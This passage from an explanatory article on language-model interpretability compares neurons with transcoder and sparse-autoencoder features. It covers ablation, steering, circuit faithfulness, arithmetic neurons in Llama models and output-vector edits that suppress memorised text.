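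The inventory reading generally fits early layers less well. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for almost none of the activations in the earliest layers and for more than half from about the middle onwards. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers contain many mixed neurons. But the trend did not hold for every transcoder. In one for Qwen 3 1.7B, neuron features made up 26% of activations in the first half of the model and 14% in the second.

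Neurons do well on broader properties. In 113 classification tasks involving sentiment, code, facts about people and other properties, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature in every model tested, with a difference in AUC of about 0.01 to 0.07. But as with the neuron for paper titles, a high score on selected texts doesn't show that a neuron represents the property.

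In a more direct test of monosemanticity, Claude read ten excerpts for each of two units, then decided which unit a further excerpt had activated. Claude did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

### "Red" as a mixture of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate *красное*, the Russian for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active at the Russian word, but none of them represents only "red". One fires at both "red" and "transparent", one fires at various colours, and one fires at similar-sounding words such as "red" and "teddy".

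In one transcoder, two features that matched no single neuron had only "red" among their strongest examples. The output direction of one was roughly

0.68 × the "red or transparent" neuron + 0.38 × the colour neuron + smaller contributions from two other neurons.

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The colour neuron helps to distinguish "red" from "transparent", so the combination is more specific than the individual neurons. If "red" is a feature of this layer, it belongs on the layer's list of features but not on the list for any of these neurons.

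The evidence for this is limited. It comes from one prompt, and a different transcoder for the same layer had no clean "red" feature in the corresponding place. Instead, it had neuron features for the same three neurons, one of which still mixed "red" with "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the model truly represents the colour and phrase features that transcoders find.

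A test on 50 random neurons suggests that the example isn't unique. The test grouped up to 4,096 strong activations of each neuron by which other neurons were active at the same time. Claude matched an excerpt to the right one of two groups 93% of the time. It was still right 76% of the time when given only strong examples from the four neurons most closely associated with each group. Which of a neuron's meanings applies therefore seems to depend on the other neurons that fire with it, and a list compiled one neuron at a time omits this information.

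Most of these results come from models not yet trained as assistants, and they cover mainly English text and only strong, sparse activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski had no systematic human ratings and did not study how dozens or hundreds of neurons might carry a feature together. Such features would be the hardest for their method to find and the strongest evidence against the inventory reading.

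### Which features return when training is repeated

If a dictionary describes something real in a layer, training it again from different random weights should give similar features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses.

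Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The table gives approximate numbers for transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active on each token. "Stable" means a close match appeared in a second run.

| Features in dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
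| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 to a million features added few stable ones. The final total of about 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer when each neuron counts once for each sign. Only 10,500 of the stable features match a neuron, so the two sets are different despite their similar size.

The other type of transcoder they trained, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, provides stronger evidence against this conclusion. With 262,000 features, it had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore reappeared in a second run without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained these features. Until someone does, their claim that most reliably learned features are neuron features holds only for some kinds of transcoder.

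A transcoder's features also depend on where training starts. In a transcoder of the first type, features that matched no neuron often kept much of their random initial direction (median cosine similarity 0.48). When the transcoder started from the neurons' input directions instead, 92% of its features ended up at least moderately similar to a neuron on the input side, compared with 11% after a random start. It reached the same training error, and did so faster. So the training objective doesn't fully determine the features, and a high proportion of neuron-like features can partly reflect the starting point.

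Features that change between runs may still reflect something stable in the layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that unstable SAE features individually contributed little to reconstruction and prediction, and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But together they reflected low-dimensional spaces that reappeared in other runs. For example, two dictionaries might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, like the simple and rotated codes for two features.

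Retraining only the dictionary leaves the model's neurons unchanged, so they pass the repeatability test automatically. A fairer comparison is to retrain the model as well. Bricken and colleagues retrained their one-layer transformer and trained a new dictionary on it. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The learned features were therefore more reproducible than the neurons, at least in this small model.

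### Weights as a sum of other parts

Parameter decomposition aims for an exact sum, like the sum over neurons, but its parts need not be neurons. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts, called parameter components, must add up to the network's original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses components of the form uvᵀ, which read direction v and write direction u. The weights of a single neuron are a special case. In the first matrix of an MLP block, neuron i's component reads wᵢ and writes only to coordinate i. A component that writes to several coordinates involves several neurons.

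The three-neuron layer from the start has input weights (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1). We can divide its first matrix into three rows, one per neuron, or into two components:

- one reads (1, 0), the direction of animal words, and writes (1, 1, −2) to the three neurons
- one reads (0, 1), the direction of numbers, and writes (1, −2, 1) to the three neurons

Only the first component has an effect at an animal word, so it is easier to name than any of the neurons, which each respond to two kinds of word. But a French word, where the stream is (−1, −1), needs both components, so some methods allow more parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank (the number of independent directions it can transmit), then groups them into larger components that may span several matrices.

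The rows and the two components add up to exactly the same matrix. A sum over neurons is therefore only one of many exact ways to divide a layer's weights, and the same is true of the layer's output. We can't tell from either division, or from the neural feature matrix, whether training produced the parts separately.

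## Ablating and steering neurons in language models

A probe or a learned dictionary can find a feature in a layer's activations even if the rest of the model never uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations of chosen neurons while the model runs and see how its predictions change.

The usual intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average over a set of inputs. The two choices can have different effects. Neuron 1 of the three-neuron layer outputs 1 for two of the four kinds of word and 0 for the others, so its average is ½ if all four are equally common. Setting its activation to ½ everywhere removes the differences between words but keeps the neuron's typical contribution. Setting it to zero also removes that contribution, which can give later layers a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Researchers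 can also copy in the neuron's activation from another input, called activation patching, or multiply the activation by a chosen number, a form of steering.

### When removals don't add up

Because later layers apply their own nonlinearities, the effects of removing two neurons need not add up. Let D(A) be the drop in some measure of performance when neuron A is missing, and D(A, B) the drop when both A and B are missing. The interaction between the two removals is

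D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B).

This is the Harsanyi interaction with the opposite sign, applied to neurons instead of input variables. The table shows three ways two neurons could support a performance of 1 that falls to 0 when both are removed.

| What the performance needs | D(A) | D(B) | D(A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
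| Both neurons are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If either of two neurons is enough for a task, removing them one at a time will make it seem that neither matters. If both are necessary, removing either one will make the model fail, so each will seem responsible for the whole performance.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured a case of redundancy in Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B. Six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers took 100 prompts on which this group had passed their tests. They removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if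 the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from the original.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the layer 5 neuron or the layer 14 neuron alone raises the divergence by 0.01 at most, but removing both raises it by 0.59. Almost all of that increase is an interaction effect. KL divergence grows more than proportionally with changes in scores, so some excess would appear even if the neurons' effects on the scores added up, but this is unlikely to account for such a large jump. The layer 14 neuron has the strongest effect of the six when it acts alone, with a divergence of 0.68, yet removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence.

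Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting". Because the six neurons are in different layers, the result is better evidence of how effects add across a model than of how they add within one layer. Redundancy varies between groups. In a group that helps the model copy words from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Faithfulness and completeness

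A circuit is a small set of a model's components that is supposed to account for a particular behaviour. Two scores test such a claim. Let m(all) be the intact model's performance and m(none) its performance when every component under study is ablated. Let m(circuit) be the performance when only the circuit is left, and m(rest) the performance when only the circuit is missing. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

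completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the whole task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't perform any of the task without it. A lower completeness score is therefore better, despite the name.

If the effects of the circuit and of everything else add up, faithfulness and completeness sum to 1. If either of two neurons is enough and the circuit contains only one of them, its faithfulness is 1, but so is its completeness, because the other neuron is still enough when the circuit is removed. Measuring only faithfulness would miss this redundancy. If both neurons are necessary and the circuit contains only one, both scores are 0. The scores can't reveal interactions inside the circuit, so a circuit containing all six "an" neurons could score well whether or not they were redundant.

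### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They measured performance as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

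They estimated how much each unit mattered, kept the units with the highest estimates and replaced the rest with their average values. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and for several kinds of unit. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those of similar quality made of MLP output coordinates. Using MLP activations instead of outputs removed much of the apparent advantage of SAE features, but circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

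The remaining gap came from the method used to estimate which units mattered. The standard method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. It averages the slope of the performance over these steps and multiplies by the total change in activation. The estimate can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, which calculates slopes while freezing the normalisation divisor and other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched SAE features. RelP also needed only one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients.

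RelP also includes a rule that makes its estimates add up. In a gated MLP, an activation is the product of two numbers, g and u. Multiplying each number by its slope credits both g and u with the full gu, so the total is twice the actual value. RelP halves both credits so that they sum to gu, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. But this sum holds by construction, so only ablation in the original model can show what happens when two neurons are missing at once.

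Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction. This is strong evidence that the model's use of grammatical number depends on relatively few neurons. However, the ablation set neurons to their average activations instead of zero. A neuron that does the same thing on every test sentence, such as signalling that a verb should come next, could therefore keep doing it without belonging to the circuit. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two verb forms, but not everything the model needs to write the sentence.

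A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second study, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Earlier work had found these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in neurons.

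For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron with at least 0.5% of the total credit for the model's top five next words, except 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. They read automatically generated descriptions of these, picked out 23 neurons that seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

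To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named a different state's capital.

They also steered the most important "say a capital" neuron alone, on all 50 questions, with multipliers from 0 to 2. In a majority of cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So a single neuron can have a large effect that fits its description, as we would hope if the inventory reading were true. The result also suggests that the model reaches the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't show that the neuron stores which city is the capital of which state, since the neuron may only determine what kind of answer the model gives.

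Other groups of neurons fit less well with the idea that a layer's features are the sum of its neurons' features. The "Dallas" group contains two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A list of what each neuron responds to might therefore not include "Dallas", even though steering the two "Dallas" neurons together has the effect expected of a "Dallas" feature.

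The study also leaves 234 of the 257 neurons without an interpretation. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. If neurons can be understood only in groups, someone has to find those groups, because a list of single neurons doesn't identify them.

### Groups found without choosing a task

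Shilov and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically, without choosing a task first. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they recorded the five neurons in each layer that seemed to matter most for the next word. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into groups.

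They counted a group as explaining a prompt, for one or more layers, if three conditions held: removing the group from those layers changed the prediction substantially, removing nearly all of the layers' MLP neurons also changed it substantially, and keeping the group while removing the others left it almost unchanged.

Some group of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. A single group explained at least 12 layers on 3.3% of prompts. Common phrases, such as "each other", were the largest class of behaviours. Retrieval and computation accounted for only 3.7% of the groups.

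The other 90% of predictions may also depend on small numbers of neurons. The method assigns each neuron to only one group at a time and looks only at the last position in the prompt, and the researchers stress that it can miss groups for several reasons. Still, the circuits it found are far from a complete inventory, because they cover a minority of predictions and usually only some of the layers.

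### Arithmetic as a sum of heuristics

Arithmetic lets us look more closely at how neurons combine, because we know the right answers and can try every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. Their account starts from the output reading, in which each active neuron slightly raises or lowers the scores of possible answers.

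In Llama 3 8B, the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter for arithmetic together had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The correct answer became easy to read from the residual stream only from layer 16 onwards. In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it.

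Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to ranges of a single operand or to remainders. Those that respond to a single operand often don't raise the answer's score directly and seem to provide information for later layers.

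A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to those from 140 to 160, and another adds 1 to every number ending in 8. The number 158 gets 3 points and no other number gets more than 2, so the model answers 158, although no neuron specifically represents 158. Each score is exactly the sum of what the neurons add, but choosing the highest score picks out the number that fits all three rules.

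Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation as heuristics. A neuron qualified if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most strongly and those expected for a rule met a threshold of 0.6. Its label therefore may not describe everything that activates it, even within arithmetic. Still, a list of single neurons and their rules seems to explain much of what the layers do for this task. The list doesn't include the answers, which come from the neurons in combination.

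### Addition as a sum of arrows

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found more structure in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that it first adds six to eight, August's number, and later converts the sum, 14, into February. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from this question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

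They located that part by training a method to find a low-dimensional subspace, a small set of directions, that carries the result. The method succeeds if swapping only this part of the stream between two prompts changes the answer as expected. The sum appeared at layer 18, in a 16-dimensional subspace for ordinary addition. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, they found 28 whose output vectors had more than 0.4 of their length in this subspace. These 28 included all the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours, except one outlier for hours.

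Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead kept only these neurons and set all the others in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the list of 28 may be missing some neurons.

The 28 neurons form groups that represent the sum as positions on circles. For a circle of period T, the number n has the position

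(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

On a circle of period 10, for example, a number's position gives its last digit, so 12 and 22 have the same position. The groups use periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the plane of its own circle, and the planes are perpendicular. Within a group, each active neuron adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, and the total points to the sum's position on that group's circle.

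A single neuron can only add its output vector or, if its activation is negative, subtract it. This is enough for period 2, where even and odd are opposite points. The model has two neurons for this period. One is active when an odd and an even number are added, the other only when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

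One neuron isn't enough for a circle of period 5, which has five positions. Suppose one neuron's activation is the cosine and another's is the sine. A sum of 22 has a remainder of 2, so the activations are −0.81 and 0.59. A sum of 23 has a remainder of 3, so they are −0.81 and −0.59, and the cosine neuron's activation is the same for both sums. The sine neuron has a different activation for each remainder, but a weighted score based on it alone can only be highest for a remainder of 1 or 4. A later layer needs both neurons to make the score highest for 2. The real neurons aren't a pure cosine and a pure sine, but the same limit applies to each of them.

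### In what sense arithmetic is additive

Both accounts depend on the exact sum over neurons, and the same neuron can fit both. A neuron that is active for every tenth addition result belongs to a period-10 group, and it could also count as a heuristic about remainders. Nikankin and colleagues say that circular features are part of a more complex mechanism.

The accounts differ in how much one can learn from a single term of the sum. A heuristic such as "between 150 and 180" makes sense on its own, but an arrow in the period-5 plane means little until the others in its group are added, because the direction of the total gives the remainder. For this feature, the group is a better unit than the neuron, and the inventory reading fails if a layer has to represent a feature in a form that a later weighted sum can pick out. The groups can be added without interference because their planes are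 perpendicular.

In neither account does the layer simply add the effects of the two operands. The trigonometric identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

shows that finding a sum's position on a circle requires products. Gated neurons can compute products because each multiplies two readings of its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading for each operand. A neuron of this kind responds to a combination of operands, and the layer then adds the neurons' responses.

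*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* independently checks the 28 neurons. In three public transcoders, most of the features that write to the addition subspace closely match one of these neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that removing these features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the drop Feucht and colleagues observed when they removed the neurons. Other features that write there had no strong effect. On this task, the learned dictionary therefore seems to have recovered the neurons, although a feature that matches one neuron represents a remainder only together with the rest of its group.

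### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

If a neuron's feature is "the result is between 150 and 180", the neuron should have the same effect however the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code. In each of three Llama models, they ranked the neurons separately for each format, then selected those near the top in all three formats.

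In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved most of the performance if the lists were long enough, which meant around 100 to 500 neurons per layer for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

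The researchers also looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the position where the model gives its answer. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Division was less consistent, and when the activations came from code, copying more neurons eventually made the results worse.

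Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations of a shared circuit. The results clearly show that the same neurons can produce the right answer in several formats, but they are weaker evidence about why the model failed. If these neurons write the answer, copying their activations from a run with the same answer also copies the answer, whatever caused the original mistake.

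The neurons' labels were less stable across formats than their importance. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. But the types assigned to a neuron in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical. So rewording a problem often changes some of a neuron's types but not all of them, and an inventory based on symbolic arithmetic alone would describe many of these neurons incompletely.

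### Editing an output vector

Ablation shows that a model uses a neuron, but it is a crude way to remove a single feature. If the neuron contributes to several features, setting its activation to zero removes its contribution to all of them. Hakimi and colleagues gave this as a reason to edit output vectors when they tried to stop models from reciting memorised text.

In the three-neuron layer, neuron 1 has the output vector (1, 0) and adds 1 to the score of "fur", whose vector is (1, 2). Suppose it also adds 2 to the score of another word, whose vector is (2, −1). Setting the neuron to zero removes both contributions. Changing its output vector to (0.8, −0.4) removes only the contribution to "fur", because (0.8, −0.4)·(1, 2) = 0, while (0.8, −0.4)·(2, −1) is still 2.

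But neuron 1 fires on numbers as well as animal words. The edit can change which words the neuron promotes but not which inputs activate it, so it applies in both cases. If the model had to predict "fur" after a number, the edit would interfere with that too.

Hakimi and colleagues tested their method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, could continue almost word for word. They allowed at most five changes to output vectors per passage. For 24.45% of the passages, at least one of 21 attempts to generate the text still succeeded. REVS, an earlier method that made about 376 changes per passage, left 32.02% recoverable. Setting the selected neurons to zero was much less effective than editing them. On the three other models they tested, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than their method did.

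The edits also spoiled 19.31% of the original model's correct predictions of the same words in texts other than the memorised passages, compared with 4.06% for REVS. General performance hardly changed after edits for a single passage, so a broad benchmark would have missed most of this damage.

On average, the damage grew much faster than the number of passages the edits targeted. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 16.59 before editing. It rose by an average of 1.30 after edits for 50 passages and by 52.88 after edits for 100. The final increase also depended on the order of the edits, ranging from 1.51 to 107.65 for the same 100 passages in three different orders. If each passage's edits did a fixed amount of damage, twice as many would do about twice as much, in any order. Part of the variation may arise because the method chooses each edit using the already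 edited model, so changing the order also changes the edits.
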